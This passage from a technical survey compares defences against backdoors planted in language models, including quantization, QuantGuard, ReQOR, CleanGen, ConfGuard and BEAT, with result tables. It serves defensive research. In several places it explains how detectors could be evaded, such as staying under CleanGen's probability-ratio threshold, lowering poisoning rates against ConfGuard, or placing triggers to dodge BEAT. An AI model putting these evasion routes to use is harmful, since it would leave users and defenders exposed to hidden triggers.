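| BadNets | 65.0 → 31.5 | 74.5 → 75.0 | 92.3 → 99.5 | 94.5 → 46.1 | 91.5 → 93.3 | 92.1 → 95.6 |
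| VPI | 13.8 → 5.0 | 81.7 → 94.7 | 72.7 → 69.4 | 99.0 → 56.9 | 90.9 → 0.0 | 92.4 → 57.6 |
| Sleeper | 5.1 → 2.0 | 13.2 → 2.1 | 9.3 → 7.4 | 54.9 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 62.3 | 58.3 → 94.2 |
| MTBA | 18.6 → 4.5 | 28.1 → 8.5 | 12.1 → 10.2 | 89.9 → 50.8 | 93.3 → 90.4 | 95.9 → 74.8 |
| CTBA | 63.3 → 36.0 | 88.7 → 78.9 | 80.2 → 93.7 | 82.2 → 31.2 | 82.2 → 81.6 | 87.8 → 94.2 |
| Mean ASR | 33.2 → 15.8 | 57.2 → 51.8 | 53.3 → 56.0 | 84.1 → 39.5 | 90.1 → 65.5 | 85.3 → 83.3 |
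| Mean MT-Bench | 2.51 → 2.37 | 2.65 → 2.77 | 3.41 → 3.35 | 4.39 → 4.35 | 4.99 → 4.70 | 5.18 → 5.10 |

The effect depends far more on the model than on the attack. In Llama-2-7B, quantization lowers ASR in all ten cases and roughly halves both averages. In Mistral, it raises ASR in five of ten cases, once by 36 points. The effect on the code injection backdoor also varies by model, with ASR dropping from 63% to 33% in CodeLlama-7B but staying at about 73% in CodeLlama-13B. MT-Bench scores hardly change for either code model.

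Quantization completely removes VPI, one of the refusal backdoors in Llama-2-13B, but this backdoor was easy to remove. Clean fine-tuning and pruning also lowered its ASR to about 1%. The average for that column drops from 90% to 66%, mostly because of VPI and Sleeper.

The Llama-2-7B results are the only real support for quantization here, but they are in doubt because BackdoorLLM reports an average attack success rate above 80% after INT4 quantization for the same five refusal attacks. Different INT4 algorithms could explain part of the gap, and so could the handling of LoRA, which Min and colleagues used to plant the backdoors. If a user quantizes the original weights but keeps the LoRA weights separate at higher precision, quantization leaves the weights that the attacker trained unchanged.

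### Defences on a quantized model

A defender may also quantize a model for other reasons, and this could stop backdoor checks from working. Pandey and Ye tested this only on image models. They planted a BadNets backdoor, triggered by a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, in two versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. One version classified everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and the other German traffic signs (GTSRB). They then ran five backdoor detectors on these models at three levels of precision.

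Four of the detectors failed even at full precision, with the standard settings from their original papers. The fifth, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change that, when applied to any image, makes the model assign that image to a given class. A class that needs an unusually small change is probably the attacker's target.

| Dataset and precision | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered ASR (%) | Neural Cleanse detects the backdoor |
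|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 90.8 | 99.8 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, INT8 | 90.8 | 99.8 | No |
| CIFAR-10, INT4 | 52.7 | 91.0 | No |
| GTSRB, 32-bit | 96.0 | 99.4 | Yes |
| GTSRB, INT8 | 96.0 | 99.4 | No |
| GTSRB, INT4 | 95.6 | 99.3 | Yes |

On CIFAR-10, quantizing to INT4 lowered the model's accuracy by 38 points and the backdoor's ASR by 9, which contradicts the idea that rounding damages a backdoor first.

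Neural Cleanse probably fails at INT8 because of its search method, not because the backdoor changes. At full precision on CIFAR-10, the target class needed a change of size 216, against a median of 282. At INT8, every class came out at exactly 27.9, which suggests that the search had stopped working. Neural Cleanse follows gradients, and Pandey and Ye argue that rounding the weights creates flat regions where gradients give no direction. However, they simulated INT4 by rounding the weights and then computing with ordinary 32-bit numbers, which keeps gradients usable. In that setting, Neural Cleanse still worked on traffic signs despite the coarser weights. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024), a paper on defending quantized models, also attributes the impracticality of many defences to poor gradients.

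The INT8 rows also involve less rounding than the label suggests. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which ordinarily converts linear layers but not convolutions, and ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of convolutions. That would explain why neither accuracy nor ASR changed at all.

These experiments don't show what happens to defences for language models, but the gradient problem should carry over. BEEAR and CROW both follow gradients, so a defender should run them before quantizing. Rounding afterwards could then partly undo a precise edit. NEEDLE changes a weight matrix to $W'$ so that $b^{\top}W' = 0$, where $b$ is the backdoor direction. If $E$ contains the rounding errors, the quantized matrix gives

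$$b^{\top}Q(W') = b^{\top}W' + b^{\top}E = b^{\top}E,$$

which is generally not zero. The layer can write along the backdoor direction again, though only through errors that have no particular connection to the trigger. This is unlikely to bring back the whole backdoor, but the defender would have to measure ASR on the quantized model to be sure.

Quantization causes a different problem for defences that act while the model runs. Seo and colleagues found that ordinary quantization shifts hidden states even in clean models, so a defender who clamps SAE features to reference values from a full-precision model would also be correcting harmless rounding effects.

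### QuantGuard: changing which way weights round

Some backdoors become active only after quantization. Running detectors before quantization, as Pandey and Ye recommend, would miss these backdoors. They also recommend monitoring the model afterwards for changes in behaviour, which could reveal them.

QuantGuard, which Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026) present in *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, prepares a model so that quantization doesn't activate such a backdoor. The defender runs QuantGuard on the full-precision model, then quantizes the result with an unmodified standard quantizer. The method mainly uses variables that control whether individual weights round up or down.

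In the earlier example, 0.06 lies between the levels 0 and 0.1, and nearest rounding takes it to 0.1. If the defender first changes the weight to 0.04, the same quantizer rounds it to 0. For a weight with rounding error $e$, rounding to the other neighbouring level gives an error of $s - e$, an increase of $s - 2e$. For 0.06 the increase is 0.02, but for −0.32 it is 0.06. Reversing the rounding therefore adds the least error for weights near the midpoint between two levels.

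Zheng and colleagues use rounding errors to guide these reversals and make the control variables differentiable, so that gradients can help find a good combination. Two further terms keep the model's output probabilities consistent and its weights close to the originals. The method needs a small set of calibration examples. They tested the method on six language models with INT8, FP4 and NF4, against backdoors that produce vulnerable code, insert content or refuse harmless requests. According to the abstract, QuantGuard lowers ASR to about the level of a clean model and largely preserves general ability.

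### An outside test of QuantGuard

Seo and colleagues tested QuantGuard against their own defence, ReQOR. They used four small models, three attacks and three behaviours: inserting the word "McDonald's", refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The test prompts contain no trigger, so ASR is the share of prompts on which the quantized model shows the attacker's behaviour. QuantGuard had 1,000 harmless calibration examples and ReQOR had 50.

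Each cell gives the average ASR over the nine combinations of attack and behaviour, then the MMLU score, both in per cent. "Random noise" means adding a random number with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each weight before quantization.

| Model | No defence | Random noise | QuantGuard | ReQOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.7 / 56.8 | 1.8 / 56.4 | 0.4 / 56.5 | 2.3 / 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.7 / 60.7 | 1.2 / 60.2 | 0.9 / 61.1 | 0.7 / 63.7 |
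| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.9 / 54.8 | 0.4 / 55.5 | 0.2 / 56.2 | 0.4 / 58.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.3 / 48.2 | 0.9 / 45.5 | 7.7 / 47.9 | 0.4 / 49.1 |

QuantGuard leaves ASR at 3.8% or less in 35 of the 36 combinations. These numbers come from a paper on a competing method, so they are good evidence that QuantGuard works on these attacks. The exception is a jailbreak backdoor in Gemma, where ASR falls only from 92% to 63%. That figure averages two number formats instead of three, leaving out INT8 because the attacked model in that case already complied with 67% of harmful requests at full precision.

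Random noise does almost as well as QuantGuard on three models and better on Gemma, so these dormant backdoors are fragile, unlike most of the ordinary ones that INT4 was supposed to remove. But QuantGuard scores 0.1 to 2.4 points higher on MMLU in all four models and doesn't require the defender to guess the right amount of noise. With a tenth of the noise, ASR stayed as high as 48% in one case, and with ten times as much, the models became much less useful.

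QuantGuard failed against a different type of attack. Average ASR was 68% without a defence and 69% with QuantGuard, while random noise reduced it only to 59%. Seo and colleagues suggest that changing how weights round to the available levels isn't enough against this attack.

Another defence, QVec, shows how much such comparisons depend on settings. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that QVec lowered refusals in Gemma-2B from 61% to 10% under FP4 while preserving benchmark scores. Seo and colleagues found that QVec lowered ASR to at most 6.2% on the first three attacks but also lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points. They used one fixed strength for every model, whereas a defender who can measure ASR might find a lower strength that works.

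### Repairing the difference between two versions of a model

ReQOR brings the comparison back to hidden states. It gives the full-precision and quantized versions of each linear module the same input, taken from the quantized model as it answers harmless prompts, and records how their outputs differ. Let $f_F(z)$ and $f_Q(z)$ be the two outputs for input $z$, and let the columns of $B$ be the main directions in which they differ. The repaired output is

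$$f^*(z) = f_Q(z) + BB^{\top}\left(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\right).$$

This is the projection from the earlier sections, but it restores the full-precision output along the chosen directions instead of deleting a backdoor part.

Seo and colleagues tested whether the choice of directions matters in three cases with undefended ASRs of 76%, 18% and 89%. Restoring the 32 main directions in each module reduced all three ASRs to zero, while restoring 32 random directions from the same space left them at 64%, 12% and 85%. Even one direction per module was enough if it came from the output differences, whereas the main direction of the raw weight differences left an average ASR of 30%. Few of the earlier experiments had such a clear control, and the results are good evidence that these backdoors depend on a small, separable part of the change that quantization causes.

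The repair uses some of the memory that quantization saves. On average, the models took up 9.7 gibibytes at full precision and 2.8 after quantization. The full version of ReQOR, shown in the table above, raised this to 4.9, while the version with 32 directions raised it to only 2.9. The smaller version was slightly less effective, leaving 7% ASR on the attack that defeated QuantGuard, compared with 0.3% for the full version. Seo and colleagues didn't test backdoors designed to stay hidden from ReQOR's harmless prompts.

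QuantGuard and ReQOR both need the full-precision weights, so they can't help someone who downloads only a quantized file. ReQOR also relies on the full-precision model behaving well, and QuantGuard seems to as well. Yang (2026), in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, writes that earlier defences against quantization-activated backdoors are hard to extend to traditional ones. This is true of ReQOR because its formula brings the quantized model closer to the full-precision model, which preserves any BadNets backdoor the full-precision model already contains.

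## Can a backdoor be stopped while the text is being generated?

A defender can also leave the suspect model's weights unchanged and intervene when the software picks each token. The backdoor stays in the model, so anyone who runs the same checkpoint without the defence is still exposed. But the defender can switch the defence off if it makes ordinary answers worse.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest change needs only the suspect model. A language model first gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$, and the software converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

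$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The user sets the temperature $T$. At $T=1$, the token probabilities are those the model learned in training. A lower temperature concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads them out. Temperature search, one of the baselines in BackdoorLLM, tries several temperatures and keeps the one at which the attacker's output appears least often.

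Raising the temperature gives other tokens a better chance against the attacker's token, but it also gives wrong tokens a better chance in ordinary text. Suppose the attacker's token has a probability of 0.99 at $T=1$, and a thousand other tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At $T=2$, its probability falls to 0.24. If the right token in an ordinary sentence has a probability of 0.90 at $T=1$, and a thousand others share the remaining 0.10 equally, its probability falls to 0.09 at $T=2$. The ordinary text suffers more because its right token had a lower probability to begin with, and a well-trained backdoor usually gives the attacker's output a very high probability.

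Temperature search also has two practical problems. It has no effect if the software always picks the most likely token, because changing $T$ never changes the order of the probabilities. The defender also needs the trigger to measure triggered ASR at each temperature.

### CleanGen: comparing two models token by token

CleanGen, which its developers presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2024, uses a second model to decide which tokens to distrust. The suspect model proposes the next four tokens. The reference model then reads all four in a single pass and computes how probable it would have found each one. For each proposed token $x_t$, CleanGen divides the two probabilities:

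$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

CleanGen keeps tokens while their ratio $s_t$ is below 20. At the first token whose ratio reaches 20, it discards that token and everything after it, inserts the reference model's token, and continues generating with the suspect model from there.

For example, suppose a trigger makes the suspect model give the word "stupid" a probability of 0.90, while the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 90, so CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference model instead gave it 0.30, the ratio would be 3 and CleanGen would keep the word. Requiring a large ratio is meant to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary differences between the two models.

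A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can reach the threshold of 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.05 or less. CleanGen therefore never replaces a token with a higher reference probability, whatever probability the suspect model gives it.

The original tests used five backdoors in 7-billion-parameter models. In the table, "time" is the average time per token relative to the undefended model.

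| Backdoor | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, CleanGen (%) | MT-Bench, no defence | MT-Bench, CleanGen | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, slanted opinions | 35 | 2 | 5.08 | 5.11 | 1.50 |
| VPI, code injection | 45 | 0 | 5.02 | 5.14 | 1.30 |
| AutoPoison, brand promotion | 20 | 0 | 6.10 | 6.09 | 1.21 |
| Chat Backdoor, several turns | 65 | 2 | 6.31 | 6.30 | 1.19 |
| Chat Backdoor, single turn | 77 | 3 | 5.81 | 5.77 | 1.32 |

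These were very good results for 2024. Pruning the model and then fine-tuning it came closest to matching CleanGen, with ASRs between 0% and 12%, but lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.9 to 2.3 points. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens on prompts without a trigger, which explains why helpfulness hardly changed. The exact threshold mattered little, since ASR stayed at 4% or less for every value tested between 5 and 50.

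The number of replaced tokens isn't a reliable sign that a backdoor has been triggered, though. For the code injection backdoor, CleanGen replaced fewer tokens on triggered prompts than on clean ones, because the attacker's line was only a small part of the program.

### Why four tokens at a time?

The extra time depends on how many tokens the suspect model proposes before the reference model checks them. If it proposes $k$ tokens, each round takes $k$ passes through the suspect model and one through the reference model. Let $q$ be the chance that CleanGen rejects a given token. If rejections are independent, a round produces $(1-(1-q)^k)/q$ usable tokens on average. If a pass through either model takes equally long, the time per token relative to the undefended model is

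$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}.$$

With $k=1$, this is exactly 2, because every token needs a pass through both models. With a large $k$, the suspect model spends time generating tokens that CleanGen later discards. *CleanGen* measures $q = 0.089$, for which the formula predicts a minimum of 1.43 at $k=4$ and 2.21 at $k=20$. The measured averages were 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93 for $k=1$, 4 and 20, so the formula somewhat overestimates the ratio but correctly identifies $k=4$ as the best setting.

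### Why speculative decoding doesn't help

*CleanGen* includes speculative decoding as a baseline. This speed-up method also combines two models. A fast draft model proposes tokens, and the main model checks several at once. In the baseline, the reference model drafted three tokens at a time and the backdoored model checked them.

In the standard procedure, the draft model proposes a token $x$ with probability $P_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and the software accepts it with probability $\min(1, P(x)/P_{\text{ref}}(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws another in proportion to $\max(0, P(x)-P_{\text{ref}}(x))$. The total probability of $x$ is therefore

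$$\min(P_{\text{ref}}(x), P(x)) + \max(0, P(x)-P_{\text{ref}}(x)) = P(x).$$

If the backdoored model assigns the word "stupid" a probability of 0.90 and the reference model assigns it 0.01, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.89. They add up to 0.90, so speculative decoding produces the word as often as the backdoored model would on its own. CleanGen instead replaces suspicious tokens with the reference model's choices.

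In the experiments, ASR with speculative decoding was 38%, 46%, 8%, 85% and 74% for the five backdoors, in the order of the table. The first, second and fifth values are within 3 points of the undefended ones, as the formula predicts. AutoPoison's ASR fell by 12 points, and the multi-turn Chat Backdoor's rose by 20. These gaps probably come from differences in software or settings, and they show roughly how much an ASR in this table can change for reasons unrelated to a defence. CleanGen reduced ASR by more than that for every backdoor except AutoPoison, whose undefended ASR was only 20%.

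### How good must the reference model be?

The reference model has to use the same tokenizer as the suspect model. Otherwise the two models would split text into tokens differently, and their probabilities wouldn't refer to the same tokens. CleanGen's developers fine-tuned a base model on 1,800 examples of ordinary chat and 200 examples that teach it to be harmless.

The CleanGen paper describes the reference model as less capable than the suspect one. As with the fine-tuned reference used for clamping, a clean model that was just as good would make the suspect model unnecessary. However, the main results seem to come from a reference model larger than the suspect models, which had 7 billion parameters. The ASRs exactly match those for a 13-billion-parameter Llama reference, and the MT-Bench scores match to within 0.04. CleanGen doesn't depend on the larger reference, since a 7-billion-parameter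 one worked about as well, with ASRs of 0% to 5%. But the paper doesn't report how helpful either reference model is on its own, so it is unclear what a user gains by keeping the backdoored model. The most likely gain is a skill that the reference model lacks, which these tests didn't measure.

The reference model doesn't have to be free of all backdoors. In six tests by the developers, the reference model had a different backdoor from the suspect model's, and ASR was still between 0% and 5%. These figures seem to cover only the suspect model's trigger. A poisoned reference model can also add its own backdoor to a system that otherwise wouldn't respond to that backdoor's trigger. Suppose a prompt contains the reference model's trigger, and the reference model gives the token its attacker wants a probability of 0.99 and the ordinary token 0.0001. The suspect model proposes the ordinary token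 with a probability of 0.5. That is 5,000 times the reference model's probability for the same token, so CleanGen replaces it with the attacker's token.

### Backdoors that CleanGen misses

Min and colleagues compared CleanGen with CROW on the five BackdoorLLM attacks. The table gives the triggered ASR for Llama-2-7B, in per cent.

| Attack | Insult, no defence | Insult, CleanGen | Refusal, no defence | Refusal, CleanGen | Refusal, CROW |
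|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 65.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 11.0 | 19.6 |
| VPI | 13.8 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 67.0 | 0.5 |
| Sleeper | 5.1 | 0.0 | 54.9 | 45.5 | 0.6 |
| MTBA | 18.6 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 55.5 | 0.5 |
| CTBA | 63.3 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 53.5 | 2.4 |

CleanGen removed the insults completely but left the refusal backdoors working 46.5% of the time on average. (BackdoorLLM reports an average of about 0.1% for CleanGen on refusal backdoors, so this weakness may depend on the setup.)

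The 5% limit suggests why refusals would be harder to catch. A model trained to be harmless almost never answers a request for camping tips with "You are stupid!", so at least one of those words should have a tiny probability. But the same model often begins answers with "I" and has learned to write "I'm sorry". Suppose the suspect model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 as the first token and the reference model gives it 0.06. The ratio is about 16, so the token stays. The reference model computes each later probability from the text so far, and once that text reads "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is the most likely continuation for that model too. CleanGen will therefore probably miss such an attack unless it catches it in the first few tokens.

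This doesn't explain why the attack success rate ranges from 11% to 67% when the attacker's sentence is the same in all five cases. The reference model also receives the trigger, which could change its probabilities, but Min and colleagues don't examine this or say which reference model they used.

In the same test, all ten models have MT-Bench helpfulness scores between 4.81 and 4.93 with CleanGen, although their undefended scores range from 1.00 to 4.43. The model that went from 1.00 to 4.81 can't have contributed much to its own answers. In these experiments, the reference model seems to have determined much more of the text than the 5% replacement rate in the original paper suggests. This helps a user whose suspect model is badly damaged, but it makes the scores weak evidence that CleanGen preserves a suspect model's own abilities.

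A gradual drift in meaning could also stay below the threshold. If each of five tokens has a ratio of 10, CleanGen keeps them all, although the suspect model assigns the whole phrase 100,000 times the probability that the reference model does. Slanted opinions could take this form, since an unfavourable answer about a politician can consist entirely of ordinary words. This weakness has not been demonstrated, however, and CleanGen lowered the ASR of the slanted-opinion backdoor to 2% in the original test.

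### When the reference model doesn't know the task

Backdoors that flip a label are harder to stop, because the attacker's output is a normal answer to a different input. Suppose a trigger makes a sentiment classifier assign "positive" a probability of 0.99 for a negative film review. A reference model that performs the task well might give "positive" 0.01, for a ratio of 99, and CleanGen would correct the label. If the reference model is less confident and gives "positive" 0.30, the ratio is only 3.3 and CleanGen would leave the wrong label in place.

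An unsuitable reference model can also make CleanGen replace clean answers that were correct. If the suspect model correctly labels a review "negative" with probability 0.98 and the reference model gives that label a probability of only 0.03, CleanGen replaces the correct label with the wrong one.

Later results fit this account. In a May 2026 test with a clean reference model matched to the task, CleanGen lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to zero for three attacks. In a May 2025 test on a backdoor that flips labels, ASR stayed near 70% and accuracy on the task fell.

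In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned CleanGen into a detector to compare it with their own method. They generated each answer once normally and once with CleanGen, and flagged the prompt if the two answers differed too much in meaning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, this flagged an average of 54% of clean prompts. On UltraChat, a dataset of general conversations, it flagged only 2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the CommonsenseQA rate was high because the reference model differed from the suspect model in size and fine-tuning data, so the two disagreed even when no trigger was present.

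This version of CleanGen took 2.42 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 1.30 in the original paper. The figures are compatible because the detector needs both an ordinary answer and a CleanGen answer, which together would be expected to take 2.30 times as long (1 + 1.30). The second model also increased memory use by about 7 gigabytes.

CleanGen works when the attacker's output is improbable under a reference model that the defender can trust and that can perform the task. Insults and inserted code are usually improbable under such a model, but refusals and wrong labels often aren't.

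### ConfGuard: runs of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, needs no reference model. It relies on how often a poisoned model sees the attacker's sentence in training. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 10% of them are poisoned, and training goes through the data three times. If every poisoned example has the same answer, the model trains on that answer

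$$10{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 3 = 3{,}000$$

times, but on each clean answer only three times. The model therefore memorises the attacker's sentence and produces it with almost no uncertainty from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues call this "sequence lock". Ordinary text contains many near-certain tokens too, such as the second half of a common phrase, but sooner or later it reaches a point where several continuations are reasonable.

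ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens for which the model's highest probability exceeds 0.99. Any other token resets the count to zero. If the count reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a suspected backdoor. The defender needs only the probability of each chosen token, which some commercial services provide. The check adds almost no time; in one test, answers took an average of 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 seconds without it.

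Wang and colleagues tested three models with a 10% poisoning rate. The five triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The main target output was a fixed command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks detected, then the percentage of clean prompts wrongly flagged, both averaged over the five triggers. SocialIQA is another multiple-choice dataset.

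| Method and model | SocialIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| ConfGuard, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |
| ConfGuard, DeepSeek-7B | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |
| CleanGen as a detector, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5 / 16.3 | 71.0 / 2.4 | 80.3 / 54.4 |

ConfGuard handles style and syntax triggers as well as rare words, which makes sense because it doesn't use the prompt. It was similarly good at detecting two other fixed outputs, a sentence recommending a link and a hidden button for a web page. CleanGen's average detection rate for the link sentence was much lower, at 16% on UltraChat. CleanGen may still have removed the sentence, since the original and corrected answers may have scored as similar on the measure of meaning that Wang and colleagues added.

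ConfGuard's false-alarm rate can be much higher than its average. It flagged 60% of clean CommonsenseQA prompts when the Qwen model had been backdoored to output the link sentence in response to the rare-word trigger. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on similar questions, which would make it assign unusually high probabilities to ordinary answers.

The tests also stopped each answer after 50 tokens, and a longer answer gives more opportunities for a run of ten. If 5% of 50-token passages cause a false alarm and passages are independent, a 500-token answer has a 40% chance of at least one ($1-0.95^{10}$). Real passages aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. Standard legal wording, famous quotations and repetitive code should be especially prone to false alarms. A defender can raise the required run length or the probability threshold, but will then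 miss more attacks.

ConfGuard's rule can miss two kinds of backdoor. A short output such as "You are stupid!" or a single label ends before the count reaches ten, unless the model continues just as confidently afterwards. A jailbreak backdoor has no single sentence for the model to memorise, and Wang and colleagues tested only long, fixed targets. On CommonsenseQA, they found that detection was weaker when the attacker poisoned less of the data, and approached 100% only at a poisoning rate of about 15%. An attacker who needs only a modest success rate might stay below the poisoning rate at which sequence lock becomes reliable.

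### BEAT: testing each prompt with a harmful request

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents BEAT, a defence against the jailbreak backdoors that ConfGuard would probably miss. BEAT looks for the disappearance of refusals rather than for the attacker's output.

To use BEAT, the defender first chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. When a user sends a prompt, BEAT appends the prompt to the probe and checks how the model responds to the combination. If the prompt is ordinary, the model still refuses the probe. If it contains a jailbreak trigger, the trigger switches off refusal for the whole input, so the model starts to comply with the probe. BEAT can run this check before the model answers the user.

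To measure the change, BEAT samples ten responses to the probe alone and ten to the combination, keeping only the first ten words of each. A small language model turns every response into a vector that represents its meaning. Let $v_i$ be the vectors for the probe alone and $v'_i$ those for the combination. BEAT pairs the two sets in the way that makes them as similar as possible, then takes the average distance within the pairs:

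$$D = \min_\pi \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left[1-\cos\left(v_i,\,v'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ assigns each response in the first set a partner in the second. This is the earth mover's distance for two sets of equal size. Suppose that refusals all have the same meaning and that a refusal is 0.8 away from a compliant answer. If the model refuses the probe ten times alone and nine times with the user's prompt, the distance is 0.08. If it refuses only twice with the prompt, the distance is 0.64. A threshold between these values separates the two prompts.

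The choice of probe matters because if the model often answers a request anyway, its refusal rate can't fall much. Yi and colleagues chose, from ten candidates, the probe with the most consistent responses. They kept the samples short because a refusal usually comes at the start, and later words only add variation in the reasons given.

The tests of BEAT covered backdoors installed by fine-tuning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model available only through an API. They also covered five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback. The AUROC averaged at least 0.996 in every group of tests. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of prompts without a trigger, BEAT caught all 100 triggered prompts in each test. Three older detectors that also need only the model's text had average AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and how the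 attacker installed the backdoor. These detectors delete words or paraphrase the prompt, so their success depends much more on the form of the trigger than BEAT's does.

BEAT's threshold is easier to set than most of the settings discussed so far, because a defender can measure the false-alarm rate on clean prompts without having a trigger. But at a 5% rate, one ordinary prompt in twenty still sets off the alarm. Each check also requires ten extra short responses, in addition to the ten for the probe alone, which the defender can reuse.

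Yi and colleagues tried two ways of evading BEAT. Cutting the number of poisoned training examples from 50 to 10 made the attack less successful, but BEAT's AUROC stayed above 0.99. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to detect, because adding the probe can disrupt the structure that activates the backdoor. AUROC fell to 0.937 with one probe and rose to 0.965 when they averaged over three. An attacker could also design a trigger that works only at the beginning of the input, where BEAT puts the probe. The main experiments don't test this directly, but an obvious response would be to put the probe after the user's prompt.

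BEAT also detected some jailbreak prompts that don't rely on a backdoor, with an average AUROC above 0.96. These prompts contain suffixes or templates that make an unpoisoned model comply with many harmful requests, so they affect the probe in much the same way as a trigger. A company that runs a chatbot can therefore use BEAT without having to know whether an attack comes from the training data or only from the prompt.

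The method wouldn't suit a targeted-refusal backdoor. The model refuses the harmful probe with or without the trigger, so the distance may hardly change. A harmless probe should work better, because the trigger would turn a normal answer into a refusal. Yi and colleagues argue that the probe must be harmful, but this concerns backdoors that undo safety training, and they don't test the reverse case.

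### Detection is not repair

ConfGuard and BEAT can only flag a suspected attack, whereas CleanGen is designed to produce a usable answer. The difference hardly matters for a jailbreak backdoor, because a safe model would also refuse the prompt. It matters much more for targeted refusal, because if ConfGuard detects the memorised refusal sentence and stops the answer, the user still gets no help with a harmless request, which is what the attacker wanted. To answer such requests, the system would need another model or a way to find and remove the trigger.

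A detection rate can't be compared directly with the attack success rate of a defence that repairs the model. Detecting 99% of triggered prompts prevents most harmful outputs if the system blocks what it detects, but it doesn't restore the normal answers. ConfGuard also can't react until the model has generated ten tokens of the attacker's output, so a system that shows or executes text as it arrives would have to hold back those tokens until the check is complete.

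## Which approach does best on the same models and attacks?

Ranking defences fairly requires running them on the same poisoned models, with the same triggers and scoring rule. BackdoorLLM comes closest to doing this for all three approaches. It tests INT4 quantization, two methods that act during generation (temperature search and CleanGen), and CROW, which counts as a disentanglement method only in the loose sense.

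### Six defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Li and colleagues applied each defence separately to Llama-2-7B-Chat models with refusal and jailbreak backdoors. The table gives the triggered attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, then perplexity, both averaged over the five attacks. The undefended jailbreak rate is a corrected figure, explained below.

| Defence | Refusal, ASR | Refusal, perplexity | Jailbreak, ASR | Jailbreak, perplexity |
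|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 7.66 | 84.24 | 7.42 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.99 | 7.66 | 83.82 | 7.42 |
| Pruning | 27.20 | 11.93 | 85.66 | 11.32 |
| INT4 quantization | 81.50 | 7.56 | 83.03 | 7.42 |
| Temperature search | 18.05 | 7.66 | 83.57 | 7.42 |
| CROW | 4.66 | 7.66 | 85.62 | 7.44 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 | 7.66 | 42.22 | 7.42 |

CleanGen and CROW nearly eliminate the refusal backdoors, while INT4 quantization hardly affects them. Clean fine-tuning is unreliable, leaving the attack success rate at 8.5% for Sleeper but 70% for BadNets. Pruning, which sets half the weights to zero, is the only defence that clearly raises perplexity. Only CleanGen substantially lowers the attack success rate of jailbreak backdoors.

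Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge whether a prompt contained a trigger, but it had trouble recognising the triggers for refusal backdoors.

### Correcting the jailbreak baseline

The paper's column of undefended jailbreak results, which averages 96.14%, is identical to its results for a different backdoor that makes the model mislabel the sentiment of a text. With that average as the baseline, every defence would appear to lower ASR by at least 10 points. The corresponding undefended jailbreak results are in the paper's table of attacks.

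| Attack | Undefended, as printed | Undefended, corrected | Fine-tuning | INT4 | Temperature | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 87.88 | 87.51 | 85.86 | 82.83 | 81.82 | 44.44 |
| VPI | 95.45 | 81.82 | 76.81 | 79.80 | 85.86 | 83.62 | 35.35 |
| Sleeper | 98.81 | 82.83 | 85.19 | 81.82 | 83.67 | 89.11 | 38.39 |
| MTBA | 87.50 | 83.84 | 83.72 | 79.80 | 80.81 | 85.12 | 39.40 |
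| CTBA | 98.94 | 84.85 | 85.86 | 87.88 | 84.69 | 88.44 | 53.54 |
| Mean | 96.14 | 84.24 | 83.82 | 83.03 | 83.57 | 85.62 | 42.22 |

The paper's discussion supports the correction. Li and colleagues write that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised the jailbreak ASR, which is impossible with the printed baseline because it is higher than every result for either method. With the corrected baseline, CROW raised ASR for four attacks and fine-tuning for two.

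These figures come from the May 2025 version of the paper. The version presented at NeurIPS later that year may have fixed the column.

Measured against the correct baseline, the average changes by less than 1.5 points for every defence except CleanGen. If each rate comes from about 99 prompts, as seems likely from the undefended figures, a single rate near 84% has a standard error of almost 4 points. Changes this small are therefore not evidence that the other defences had any effect.

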